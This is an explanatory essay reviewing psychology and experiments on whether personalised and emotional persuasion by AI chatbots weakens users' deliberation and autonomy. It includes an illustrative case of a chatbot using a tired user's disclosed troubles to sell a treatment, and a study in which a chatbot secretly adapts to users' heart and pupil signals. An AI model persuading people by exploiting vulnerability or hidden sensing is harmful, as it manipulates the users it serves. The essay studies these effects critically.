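# How personalised persuasion by AI systems affects users' deliberation and autonomy

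## The worry, and the psychology behind it

Persuasion is any attempt to change a person's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication, whether by fair or unfair means. AI systems can now tailor these attempts to individuals. Advertising and recommendation systems choose what each user sees, and chatbots built on large language models (programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce new text) can fit every reply to the person writing. Psychologists and philosophers have asked how this affects deliberation, the effortful weighing of reasons for and against before accepting a claim or making a choice. They have also asked how it affects autonomy, roughly a person's governing of their own beliefs and choices. Discussions often conflate whether AI persuades people, through what mental process it does so, and whether that process wrongs or diminishes them. These questions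 are separate, because a system could be effective at persuading people by giving them good reasons.

Suppose a woman has told a chatbot, over several weeks, that she sleeps badly and is behind on her rent. At two in the morning she writes to it again. The reply mentions her bad nights and money troubles in a caring tone, and recommends an online insomnia treatment that she can pay for in instalments. She signs up before going back to bed. *Algorithmic Seduction* (James et al., 2026) gives a similar example from advertising, in which a sleepless person starts to see ads for expensive health products when they are most vulnerable.

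Many people would feel that something has gone wrong here, even if the treatment works. One common explanation has five steps:

1. AI systems can tailor content to a person and charge it with emotion, and this adds persuasive force.
2. Such content raises cognitive load, the demand that a task makes on the limited capacity of working memory.
3. Load leads people to decide automatically, by fast, low-effort judgement that relies on cues, habits or feelings.
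4. Influence that works this way is manipulation.
5. Manipulation reduces autonomy.

Authors seldom set out all five steps in order. James and colleagues come close, describing emotional cues that make people act without much thought, users who face too much information and, at the end, a loss of personal freedom. Kong (2025), in *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI*, links step 3 to step 4 by pairing manipulation with quick, intuitive thinking and rational persuasion with slow, careful thinking. Kong assumes this pairing, and much depends on it. Experiments can test steps 1 to 3, but steps 4 and 5 also depend on what manipulation and autonomy are, which experiments can't settle.

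### Two theories of persuasion

The middle step of the argument comes from social psychology, mostly from two theories developed around 1980. Researchers still start from these theories. For example, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, use both to frame their work on persuasive language models.

The elaboration likelihood model was developed to reconcile contradictory results. An expert source, for example, made messages more persuasive in some experiments, made no difference in others, and occasionally backfired. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, proposed that the effect depends on how much the audience engages in "elaboration", which means scrutinising the arguments in a message and relating them to what they already know about the issue. When people elaborate a lot,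 persuasion takes the "central route" and the outcome depends on the quality of the arguments. When they elaborate little, it takes the "peripheral route", and they respond to cues such as an attractive speaker, a pleasant mood or the number of arguments. One citizen might judge a proposed tax reform by consulting tax attorneys and reworking their own return under the new rules, while another might back it because the Treasury Secretary seems credible.

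Elaboration needs both motivation and ability. Motivation rises when a topic matters to the person. Ability depends on things like prior knowledge, how easy the message is to understand and whether anything distracts from it. In the model, cues count for more and arguments for less if either is low. The woman with insomnia is highly motivated, because she cares very much about sleep and money, but at two in the morning she may have little ability to assess a treatment. Petty and Cacioppo expect such a person to do whatever thinking she can and rely on shortcuts for the rest. If her ability returns while she still cares, she may then think the matter through.

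The worry about AI usually overlooks other predictions of Petty and Cacioppo's model. People who scrutinise an argument less are less likely to notice its strengths as well as its flaws. An overtaxed audience should therefore help a persuader with a weak case and hurt one with a strong case. Psychologists have tested this prediction since the 1970s by giving people distracting tasks. Petty and Cacioppo also expect attitudes formed with little scrutiny (the peripheral route) to fade sooner, give way more easily to counterarguments and predict behaviour less well. This is somewhat reassuring if the fear is of lasting changes in belief, but some persuaders want only a single purchase, and constant reminders can sustain a weak attitude.

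In Petty and Cacioppo's model, people can also think carefully about an appeal to feeling. They discuss an experiment with two advertisements for a flavoured coffee, one that promised a cosy evening and one that described the taste. People who care a lot about the image they project would pay more for products advertised in the first way. Petty and Cacioppo count this as the central route because, for those people, image was one of the product's merits. A chatbot's caring tone could work similarly, since warmth is a real merit in a chatbot for someone who wants company at night. But it is hard to see how the chatbot's warmth could be a merit of an insomnia treatment it recommends.

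The other theory, the heuristic-systematic model, contrasts two ways of processing a message. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) described systematic processing, in which people work through the arguments, and heuristic processing, in which they apply a simple rule such as "people generally agree with people they like". Chaiken recruited 207 students for the first of two experiments. They read an interview with a university administrator who either praised or insulted undergraduates and then defended an unpopular position with either two or six arguments. Some students expected to discuss that topic at a later session. Those students' opinions shifted more after six arguments than after two, and the administrator's likability made no significant difference. Among students who expected to discuss a different topic, the likable administrator shifted opinions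 by 2.59 points on a 15-point scale and the unlikable one by 1.18, while the number of arguments had no significant effect.

This founding result of the field was weaker than its reputation suggests. In the statistical tests, the two groups of students did not differ significantly. A second experiment, with 80 students, found a significant difference between people for whom the topic mattered and people for whom it did not, but almost all of the clear evidence came from those for whom it did not. Among them, one argument from a likable speaker moved opinion by 4.68 points, while five arguments from an unlikable speaker moved it by 2.18. Both experiments varied how much people cared, but not how much mental capacity they had to spare, which is what step 3 is about.

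The theory came to include capacity as a second condition for systematic thinking. In a later account, *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) cite studies in which cues alone tended to guide judgement when people knew little about the topic, were short of time or were in a situation that reduced their capacity. They explain the general pattern with two principles: people prefer the least effortful way to a judgement, and they think only until they feel confident enough. The gap between actual and desired confidence drives effort, so people begin to think systematically when a shortcut cannot close that gap, provided they have capacity to spare.

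The theory implies that personalised content could make people think either more or less. A message about a person's own insomnia and rent is highly relevant to them, and relevance raises the confidence they want before deciding, so they should think more. But a source that seems familiar and kind may raise the confidence they already have, which should make them think less. The theory does not predict which effect will be larger.

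The model also allows both kinds of processing at the same time. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe an experiment in which people read about a new answering machine, in text attributed either to *Consumer Reports*, a respected testing magazine, or to a pamphlet from the discount chain Kmart. Some participants believed that their opinion would count. When the text mixed strong and weak arguments, these participants thought about it carefully, but the source still influenced their thoughts. Unmotivated participants simply followed the source. A cue can therefore shape deliberation as well as bypass it, so a chatbot's tone could still affect users who think hard. Chaiken and Ledgerwood present this as a difference from Petty and Cacioppo, whose two routes they read as mutually exclusive. However, Petty and Cacioppo's 1986 text describes a continuum along which cues become relatively less important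 as scrutiny increases.

### System 1 and System 2

Popular writing mostly uses the labels System 1 and System 2. The psychologist Keith Stanovich introduced them in 1999 as neutral names for two lists of properties, and Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made them famous. System 1 is usually described as fast, effortless, automatic and often unconscious, and System 2 as slow, effortful, controlled and conscious. Kong matches these with heuristic and systematic processing, which is understandable because both persuasion theories also divide thinking in two.

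The persuasion theorists Petty and Cacioppo write that the central and peripheral routes are not the same as controlled and automatic processing. Effortful thought does not count as elaboration unless it is about the issue itself. For example, a listener may notice that a speaker is arguing against the speaker's own interests, infer that the speaker must be honest, and accept the conclusion. This is the peripheral route because the listener has reasoned, perhaps quite hard, about the speaker and not about the issue. Petty and Cacioppo also compare it to a student who has not revised for an exam and may choose answers by an elaborate theory of how examiners order the options, which has no bearing on the subject of the exam.

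According to Chaiken and Ledgerwood, heuristics are relatively automatic in that they take little effort, and they can shape a judgement without the person noticing. People can also use them deliberately, and often sensibly, as when someone decides to follow a doctor's advice because doctors usually know best.

### Load and the conditions people confuse with it

Working memory is the small store in which people hold and rework information while they think, and cognitive load is the demand a task makes on it. Researchers estimate load from self-report, performance on a second task or bodily signs. A long contract full of cross-references imposes a lot of load, while a short, friendly message may impose hardly any.

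People who raise the worry tend to merge cognitive load with other conditions. James and colleagues discuss boredom, tiredness, stress, loneliness, emotional bias and an excess of choices without saying whether these work in the same way. Several such conditions plainly differ. Emotional arousal is a state of activation, such as fear or excitement, that can accompany a very simple task. Time pressure limits how long a person has to decide, however easy the decision. Distraction draws attention away from the message, for example to a television in the same room. Fatigue reduces what a person can or will do, whatever the task demands.

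These conditions can cause one another. Worrying may use up an anxious person's working memory, and a distracting task adds cognitive load. The conditions still call for different evidence and different remedies. A night's delay before payment would help a user who is tired or in a hurry, but would do little for one who could not understand the terms at any hour. Experimenters manipulate at least some of these conditions separately. To suppress reflective thinking in the laboratory, they usually either add a second task that occupies working memory or impose a short deadline.

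The woman with insomnia shows why this matters. Step 2 requires that the content itself raise cognitive load, but she was tired before the chatbot's reply arrived. The reply may have taken advantage of her fatigue, but nothing suggests that it added to it, and a few kind sentences are not hard to read. Step 2 may well be false in the kind of case that makes the argument attractive.

### The dispute over two kinds of thinking

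A different problem with step 3 is the word "automatically", which suggests a decision that is quick, takes little effort, escapes notice and cannot easily be stopped. Critics of two-system theories argue that these properties do not reliably occur together.

Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued in 2009 that two-system theories lack conceptual clarity and rest on insufficient evidence, and they questioned whether the paired properties occur together as the theories seem to require. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer noted in 2011 that six either-or properties allow 64 (2⁶) combinations, of which a strict two-system theory would permit only two. They argued that intuitive and deliberate judgements both follow rules, so one theory can cover both. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) had made a similar argument about persuasion, proposing a single route where the two persuasion theories each have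 two.

The bluntest version comes from Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), who argue in *The Insidious Number Two* that nobody has shown consciousness, efficiency, intentionality and controllability to correlate. One of their examples, retold in the essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, is a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Asked what the ball costs, people first think of 10 cents, though the correct answer is 5. No experiment has found a way to make people think of a different wrong answer first, so in that sense the response is uncontrollable. But it is also intentional, because it occurs only to people who are trying to solve the puzzle, so it fits neither System 1 nor System 2.

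Evans and Stanovich (2013) concede a surprising amount in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, the main defence of such theories. Both have dropped the labels System 1 and System 2, which suggest exactly two systems in the brain. They prefer the terms Type 1 and Type 2 processing, and define each type by one property. Type 2 processing needs working memory, which it uses to reason about imagined possibilities without confusing them with reality. Type 1 processing is autonomous, meaning it runs whenever its trigger appears and needs no controlled attention. Other features, such as speed and awareness, usually accompany one type or the other but can be missing in a given case. Evans and Stanovich also reject the idea that Type 1 processing causes all errors. Type 2 processing can be more or less careful, so thinking casually doesn't mean a person has stopped deliberating.

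Their best evidence comes from reasoning puzzles that set logic against belief. In one, the premises are that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive, and the conclusion is that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but does not follow, and 71 per cent of participants accepted such arguments as valid. Only 10 per cent did when the conclusion was both invalid and unbelievable. In later experiments, people answered such puzzles under a short deadline or while holding other material in memory. Their logical accuracy fell, and belief influenced their answers more. If the extra burden had only made the task harder, guesswork should have weakened the influence of both logic and belief. People seem instead to have fallen back on a ready-made response, as step 3 predicts, although believing a plausible conclusion is quite different from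 buying a treatment.

Evans and Stanovich also describe "hostile environments", in which someone else has worked out which cues trigger people's quick responses and arranges those cues for profit, as in advertisements or supermarket floor plans. Quick responses serve people well where familiar cues are reliable, but badly in these environments. Such an environment is close to what people fear from a persuasive chatbot, and it does not require cognitive load. A defender of the worry could drop step 2 and argue from well-chosen cues alone.

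The dispute continued after 2013. Evans, Stanovich and three colleagues repeated that a dual-process theory could rest on a single property that a process either has or lacks. Melnikoff and Bargh replied that a property that correlates with nothing else yields no predictions. They also quoted the defenders' own papers, which still regularly describe Type 1 processing as fast, undemanding and unconscious. The second complaint is fair, but the first seems overstated as a criticism of the 2013 paper, which predicts some correlations under specified conditions and reports evidence for them. Still, the defenders can keep their theory only by giving up the claim that the Type 1 features reliably occur together, and popular versions of the worry depend on that claim.

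### What the argument loses if the critics are right

Step 3 holds in a narrow form. Cognitive load leaves people less working memory for weighing reasons, which critics can accept. This is close to a truism if Type 2 processing is by definition the kind that needs working memory. It is still unclear what overloaded people do instead. According to both persuasion theories, they follow cues, but they might also put the decision off or refuse.

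The inference from step 3 to step 4 is harder to defend. Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative, but few would say that it is manipulative just because the person made little effort. The charge of manipulation rests on the idea that the person did not notice the influence or could not resist it. If people can make little effort and still have awareness and control, then evidence of low effort does not show that they lacked either. For example, a researcher who finds that chatbot users decide within seconds has measured their speed, but would need separate evidence for whether they were weighing reasons, whether they knew what was influencing them, and whether they could have stopped.

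The woman with insomnia may have thought that it was late, that she couldn't judge this now, and that the chatbot had given her good advice before, so she would go with it. If so, she was following a cue to save effort, but she knew she was doing so and could cancel in the morning. Another user might press the same button just as fast without realising that the mention of her rent had anything to do with the sale. The word "automatic" covers both responses, but the case for calling the influence manipulative is much stronger for the second user.

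## What personalisation is, and how much it adds to AI persuasion

Personalisation means fitting content to one person, as the chatbot did when it brought the woman's rent into its recommendation. Step 1 of the argument is that this makes a message more persuasive. Whether it does depends on the kind of personalisation, and people often treat three kinds as one. A system can draw on a stored profile, such as notes from the woman's earlier chats. It can respond to what she writes in the current chat. It can also adapt to her momentary state, for example by treating a message sent at two in the morning as a sign that she is tired.

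### How a language model personalises

The simplest way to use a stored profile is to write it into the prompt, the text that a model receives before it replies, without changing the model itself. In a Google DeepMind study, *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had one model turn each participant's survey answers into a short description, which they then put into a chatbot's instructions. For example, a high score for "need for cognition" became "likes mental challenges". Commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT do something similar when they save facts about a user and draw on them in later chats.

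A system can also keep a record of what has worked on someone. *MERIT* (2026) describes a system for selling insurance, designed around constructed customer profiles called personas. After each conversation, a language model writes a summary. The system also stores how well the persona responded to logical, emotional and credibility-based appeals, and how it negotiated. When the system next talks to that persona, it retrieves the relevant entries and puts them into the prompt, along with eight stored lessons about how to act. A human salesperson with good notes can do much the same, but not for millions of customers.

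A chatbot can adapt to a user without stored data about them, because it generates each reply from the conversation so far. If a user objects that a policy would cost too much, the next reply can address that objection.

A system needs some current sign of a person's momentary state to adapt to it. Watches, earbuds and headsets can supply heart rate and similar measurements, and software can add these to the prompt before every reply.

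### What a stored profile adds

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Their experiments involved 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 and explained their rating in writing. Most then chatted with a model instructed to argue for a set position, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rated the position again.

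The researchers gave the models personal information in three ways. In one experiment they added the participant's first rating and written reasons to the prompt. In another they fine-tuned models by training them further on about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations. Roughly half of these came with the participant's rating, reasons and nine other facts, including age, party, ideology and trust in AI. They also trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn the chatbot drafted 12 or 20 replies, and the reward model picked the one it rated most persuasive. In a random half of conversations, the reward model was also given the participant's personal information.

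Averaged over all three methods, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points of attitude change. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, ran from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so personalisation accounted for about 4.6 per cent of the effect (0.43 ÷ 9.4). An instruction to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a bare instruction to be persuasive. With a sample this large, the gain from personalisation is probably real, and a large average effect is unlikely to have been missed.

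Earlier studies had suggested that personalisation adds much more. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven experiments with 1,788 people. The researchers had ChatGPT and its predecessor write advertisements and political appeals for different psychological types, such as one iPhone advertisement for an enthusiastic extravert and another for a reserved, quiet person. People tended to prefer the version that matched them on extraversion or openness to experience, but not on agreeableness. In one experiment, people were willing to pay about $33 more for the phone in the extravert's advertisement for each standard deviation they scored higher on extraversion.

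Most of these results are ratings of a message, however, and people can call an advertisement persuasive without changing their minds or buying anything. In one of the stricter experiments, where each participant saw only one version of a message, matched messages still got higher ratings but had no significant effect on how much people would pay or donate. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky also measured ratings. They showed real Facebook political advertisements to samples of 440 and 804 people, who rated advertisements as more persuasive when they fitted their own openness to experience.

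Most of the experiments by Matz and colleagues also compared a matching message with a mismatched one, not with a good general message. If introverts dislike an advertisement about parties, matching will appear to work even if a plain advertisement would have done just as well. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) separated the benefit of matching from the harm of mismatching by comparing generic, personalised and falsely personalised fundraising posts, some written by people and some by OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Readers could split a real ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. In the first experiment, with 658 people, falsely personalised posts did worse than generic ones. In the second, with 642, personalised posts did better than generic ones. Accurate personalisation may therefore make a message more persuasive, but some of its apparent benefit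 in other studies could come from mismatched messages putting people off.

The best-known evidence for powerful personalisation has recently become weaker. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated a social or political question for about ten minutes with either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4. Half the time, the opponent received six facts about the person: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. People who debated GPT-4 with these facts had 81.2 per cent higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who debated a human without them. When these two kinds of opponent were not equally persuasive, personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4 per cent of the time.

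That comparison changes both the kind of opponent and the information it had, so isolating personalisation requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts. The original article reported a significant difference here (P = 0.04). In *Author Correction* (2026), published in September, Salvi and colleagues withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. On the corrected figures, the facts raised the odds by 48.7 per cent, with a confidence interval from a 2.9 per cent decrease to a 127.6 per cent increase (P = 0.07). The researchers now urge caution about crediting personalisation. Their analysis of the debates found that GPT-4 wrote in a very similar style with and without the facts. Human debaters got no significant benefit from the same information.

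This correction matters more because few studies have compared personalised AI with human persuaders. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found seven studies of AI and human persuasion that met its criteria, and only the one by Salvi and colleagues had a personalised condition.

### Crude profiles or a weak effect?

Researchers disagree about why the results differ. Hackenburg and Margetts used a leading model of the time to tailor political messages to ten demographic attributes, and found that the tailored messages were no more persuasive than untailored ones. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who had worked together on the personality experiments, objected that the model had hardly tailored the messages. They also argued that simple demographic facts were the wrong basis for tailoring, and that rich psychological information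 would work better. *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) defended the experiment.

Hackenburg and Margetts accepted the point about weak tailoring but defended their choice of facts. They replied that party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns can obtain this information but rarely know a voter's personality. They added that their experiment had measured attitude change directly, and that they had claimed only that giving a current model a list of facts about a person would not guarantee that personalisation works.

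The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues partly settle this. Their models had people's own reasons for their views, which are richer and more relevant than a demographic list, but the gain from personalisation was still small. The models had no personality profiles, however, so Teeny and Matz could still be right about psychological data. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) offers only indirect evidence, because it did not test tailored advertisements against untailored ones. It found that AI-written advertisements tailored to personality types did about as well as human-written ones, while AI-written advertisements using general appeals, such as authority or popularity, were chosen over human-written ones 59.1 per cent of the time.

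Experiments from 2026 give little support to the idea that newer models have changed how much personalisation adds to persuasion. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, invented a city that had to decide on a budget for the risks of a flood barrier. Their 407 participants first read the experts' recommendation and then talked to an assistant that used GPT-5.4 to argue against it. Everyone got the same arguments, but for some participants the assistant announced that it would explain things in terms of their work, studies or hobbies, and then did so.

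This made the assistant less persuasive. When its tone was neutral, explanations that referred to the person's background reduced confidence in the experts by about 7 points less, on a 100-point scale, than explanations that didn't. A warm tone made up for the loss, but the combination was no more persuasive than a neutral assistant without personalisation. The personal references made the answers about 21 words longer without adding information about floods, which may have diluted the arguments. They may also have made the attempt to persuade more obvious. Neither explanation is certain, and the effect was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the length and readability of the answers. Personalisation had no detectable effect on decisions. In every version, 54 to 60 per cent of people who had first approved the budget later rejected it.

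Yazan and colleagues also describe research by Lin and colleagues on political chatbots. After three experiments in which every chatbot personalised its answers, personalisation ranked as the most effective strategy in an analysis. Lin and colleagues then ran a fourth experiment with an unpersonalised comparison group and found no significant difference. Without such a group, researchers can easily credit personalisation for persuasion that would have happened anyway.

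These experiments all used short profiles or single encounters, but many people worry about a chatbot that has come to know someone over time, like the one in the insomnia example. Akbulut and colleagues came closer to this case by having 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had summaries of their earlier conversations, another's had a description of each person based on a long survey, and a third's had neither.

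People clearly noticed the personalisation, but it did not make them feel closer to the chatbot or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a final task about new uses for a household object. After the first day, both personalised groups were less inclined to take its advice. The chatbot's memory cannot explain this, because on the first day it had no earlier conversations to remember. The instructions to personalise may have made the chatbot seem presumptuous.

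Two exploratory results point the other way. People whose chatbot had a memory accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions in the final task. The rate at which they revealed personal information also rose faster, which could matter because each disclosure gives such a chatbot more information to use. The researchers did not correct these results for the number of comparisons they made, so either could be chance. The chatbot was also giving advice rather than promoting a product or a party, and people had only five conversations with it, whereas a regular user may build up months of messages. The study gives no sign that memory makes people pliable within a week, but it provides little evidence about effects over a year.

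### What a conversation adds

Even a chatbot with no stored profile tailors what it says. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the models without personal information still read each message from the participant before replying. If someone opposed a new railway line because of noise, a model with her written reasons could start with noise, while a model without them would have to wait until she mentioned it, perhaps one message later. The 0.43 points therefore measure only what stored information adds to a conversation that is already tailored to the person.

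The same researchers compared conversation with a 200-word persuasive message that participants could only read. Conversation moved people 2.94 points further than the message (41 per cent more) when OpenAI's GPT-4o produced both, and 3.60 points further (52 per cent more) with GPT-4.5. These gains are about seven and eight times as large as the gain from stored profiles.

Tailoring may not explain the whole difference. The conversations lasted nine minutes and seven turns on average, and people in them read more text, met more factual claims and spent longer on the issue than people who read a short message. Writing down one's own view might matter too. A cleaner test would give some participants the chatbot's side of someone else's conversation on the same issue, so that they read just as much but none of it responded to what they had said. Until someone runs a test like that, the 41 and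 52 per cent are better read as upper estimates of what responsiveness contributes.

There is also some reason to doubt that models work out what a person needs to hear. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) designed a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policies. The target knows only some of the facts about the policies. To win, the persuader must reveal the right facts and withhold others, depending on what the target already knows and cares about. In some rounds the persuader could see this information, and in others it had to ask.

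When the target was a simple program that responded only to relevant facts, OpenAI's model o3 did very well if it could see the target's knowledge and values, but no better than chance if it had to find them out. Human persuaders did moderately well either way. When the targets were people, o3 outperformed the human persuaders, and the difference was significant when it could see what the target knew and valued. o3 seemed able to persuade people without first working out what they knew and valued, perhaps through fluent general arguments. Newer models may be better at asking the right questions. But a chatbot may answer every objection without having understood the person, and some of its success may come from arguments that would have worked on almost anybody.

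### Reading a person's state

For *Sensed but Not Told* (November 2026), a very small study of personalisation, Wei, Qu and colleagues recruited 24 people through a university. Each participant held four spoken conversations in a virtual-reality headset that could measure heart rate and pupil size throughout. In each conversation, a chatbot using GPT-4 Turbo argued against an opinion the participant held.

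In two of the four conversations, the chatbot received these measurements at every turn, as figures for how much the person's heart rate and pupils had varied, along with their resting levels. It also had instructions to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt its reply without mentioning the signals. The researchers told participants about the sensing only halfway through, after each person had had one conversation with hidden sensing and one without sensing.

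During that first half, participants gave the chatbot an average persuasiveness rating of 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without. The difference of 1.42 points had a confidence interval from 0.66 to 2.17, and it shrank once people knew about the sensing. Attitudes moved too. Across all four conversations, sensing went with an extra shift of 0.57 points towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale. People moved at least one point its way in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing, compared with 12 of 46 without. (The researchers left out three conversations in which the participant had started out neutral.)

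The chatbot was also more assertive with sensing on. Only 68 per cent of its replies contained a question mark, against 92 per cent with sensing off, and conversations were slightly shorter. This suggests a simpler explanation for the results, that people found a more assertive chatbot more convincing. If so, the effect came from a general change of style and had little to do with adapting to each person's heart and pupil signals.

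The design cannot rule this out, because the chatbot received both the signals and the instructions to adapt in the same conversations. In a preliminary test, four judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in nearly all replies when the chatbot had both signals and instructions, in 15 per cent when it had only the instructions, and in 3 per cent when it had only the signals. So the signals affected what it wrote, but nobody checked whether the chatbot had read anyone's emotions correctly. A comparison with false signals, perhaps taken from another participant, would show whether accuracy mattered.

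With only 24 participants, the estimates are also very uncertain. The confidence interval for the attitude shift ran from 0.06 to 1.07, so it includes anything from almost no shift to a full point. Small studies that find a significant effect also tend to overestimate it. Participants discussed different topics in different conversations, so some of the difference could come from the topics. The results from Wei and colleagues are a good reason to run a larger experiment, but so far they are only weak evidence for step 1.

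### What step 1 can claim about tailoring

There is good evidence that AI systems tailor what they write and that talking with one persuades people more than reading a short message from it. The evidence that a detailed profile makes an AI system much more persuasive is far weaker. On average, profiles have added little to conversations that were already persuasive, and clumsy references to a person's background may put people off. An average can hide larger effects on some people, and a gain of half a point may matter to a campaign that reaches millions. But neither possibility shows that personalisation has an especially powerful influence on the typical user.

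In the persuasion experiments, the researchers fixed which product, cause or opinion the message would promote and varied only how it made the case. A company with profiles of its users can also choose what to promote, to whom and when. For the woman with insomnia, it mattered a great deal that the system offered her that treatment, on those terms and at that hour, while wording the message to suit her personality may have mattered little. Step 1 is more plausible as a claim about choosing the offer, its audience and its timing, but experiments that hold the offer fixed can't show how much those choices add.

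## Emotional engagement and its effect on judgement

Step 1 of the argument also claims that emotion makes AI systems more persuasive, and the later steps imply that it does so by weakening deliberation. Emotional engagement takes several forms. A message can appeal to feeling, for example through a story about a suffering animal. A chatbot can be warm throughout a conversation, so that the user feels understood, and it can flatter users and agree with them. Users can also grow attached to it over weeks of use. The woman with insomnia may have experienced all of these by the night she buys the treatment, but each would affect her thinking differently.

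An emotional appeal might fix a user's attention on one vivid thought, such as another sleepless night, and crowd out duller ones, such as the total cost of the instalments. Warmth might make her trust the chatbot, feel sure sooner and stop deliberating. If the chatbot agreed with her, she would not hear from it the kind of objection that often makes people think again. Attachment might make it unpleasant to refuse advice or end a conversation, so she could weigh her options carefully and still give in because refusing would mean losing something she values.

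Emotions differ in how they affect careful thought. In 2001 the psychologists Larissa Tiedens and Susan Linton compared emotions that usually involve a sense of certainty, such as anger and contentment, with emotions that involve uncertainty, such as fear. People feeling the more certain emotions relied more on whether a message came from an expert, stereotyped more and paid less attention to the quality of arguments. If this holds for chatbots, a chatbot that makes users angry or contented should reduce their scrutiny, while one that frightens them might increase it. But fear could also reduce scrutiny if worry takes up working memory. The claim that emotional content weakens deliberation is therefore too vague to test unless it specifies the emotion.

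### Appeals to feeling

Emotional appeals have changed people's opinions less than facts have. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, compared rhetorical strategies in its large 2025 experiments on political persuasion. It told some models to tell stories, to connect the issue to the person's moral values ("moral reframing"), or to draw out people's own experiences before making a case ("deep canvassing"). None of these models persuaded people as much as models told to give facts and evidence. Those told to use moral reframing or deep canvassing were even less persuasive than models simply told to be persuasive.

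Opinions are not actions, though, and emotion might matter more for what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested this with real petitions on subjects such as child poverty and the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. In the second of two experiments, 9,950 UK adults talked either to a model that was trying to get them to sign or, in the control group, to one that discussed a neutral topic. The persuading models used one of eight strategies:

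- Emotional activation used vivid images and talk of injustice to arouse empathy and outrage.
- Anticipated regret had people imagine how they would feel if they did nothing.
- Commitment escalation led them from shared values to stated intentions and then to a pledge.
- Implementation intentions had them plan when, where and how they would act.
- Identity labelling encouraged them to see themselves as people who act on their values.
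- Two strategies gave information, either about the issue or about what one person's action could achieve.
- A combined strategy let the model choose freely among the others.

Conversations using any of the eight strategies raised the share of people who signed the petition, by 19.7 percentage points on average. The combined strategy had the largest effect (23.7 points), followed by implementation intentions (21.2) and commitment escalation (20.6), while information about the issue had the smallest (16.2). Emotional activation and anticipated regret fell between 16.2 and 20.6 points, so each was at most 4.4 points more effective than information alone. Averaged over the strategies, participants were also 6.1 points more likely to donate 25 pence to the organisation behind the petition.

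Of the eight strategies, giving information about the issue was the most effective at changing attitudes and the least effective at getting signatures. Across the strategies, attitudes moved more where people reported learning more (a correlation of 0.85), but signing showed no such pattern (−0.16). Most of the effect on signing came from people who already supported the cause. They may have had good reasons for years without acting on them, and needed a prompt more than an argument, so the lack of a link between learning and signing does not show that they signed without thinking. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants afterwards how strongly they had felt various reactions, people generally reported the one their chatbot's strategy aimed at. The researchers did not measure how carefully anyone had weighed the decision, so the petition results show that emotional appeals can move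 people to act, but leave open whether those people acted on feeling instead of thinking it through.

Emotional language made less difference in a smaller study of charitable giving. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people talk for three minutes to a chatbot raising money for a fictional wildlife charity. Some versions of the chatbot told personal stories in emotional language and others used statistics. The versions also differed in how optimistic and authoritative they sounded. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to give.

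The emotional and statistical versions raised similar amounts, although people judged the statistical chatbots more competent. People found pessimistic chatbots less trustworthy and less competent than optimistic ones, and felt worse after talking to them. They still gave slightly more to the pessimistic chatbots, but the difference was at the edge of statistical significance. Empathy for the cause did not differ significantly between versions. People who felt more empathy gave more, but this may be because some people are both more sympathetic and more generous.

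This experiment was a weak test of emotional language. In a separate check, fewer than half of the people who talked to a pessimistic chatbot that used statistics recognised its style as rational, perhaps because grim figures about dying animals are upsetting. Still, the gap between what people felt about a chatbot and what they did also appeared in an earlier charity study. Wei and colleagues, whose chatbot adapted to hidden heart-rate and pupil readings, describe both studies as finding changes in trust and empathy but no consistent changes in donations. A researcher who measured only trust could easily have overestimated how much the chatbots influenced giving.

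### Warmth and rapport

Warmth might lower a person's guard even when the chatbot makes no emotional appeal. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions that develop around chatbot use, suggests that feeling understood and validated can itself shape a person's beliefs, regardless of what the chatbot validates. If so, a user might accept a false claim about medicine because the conversation felt kind. This proposed mechanism comes from reasoning about severe cases, which may be a poor guide to ordinary users.

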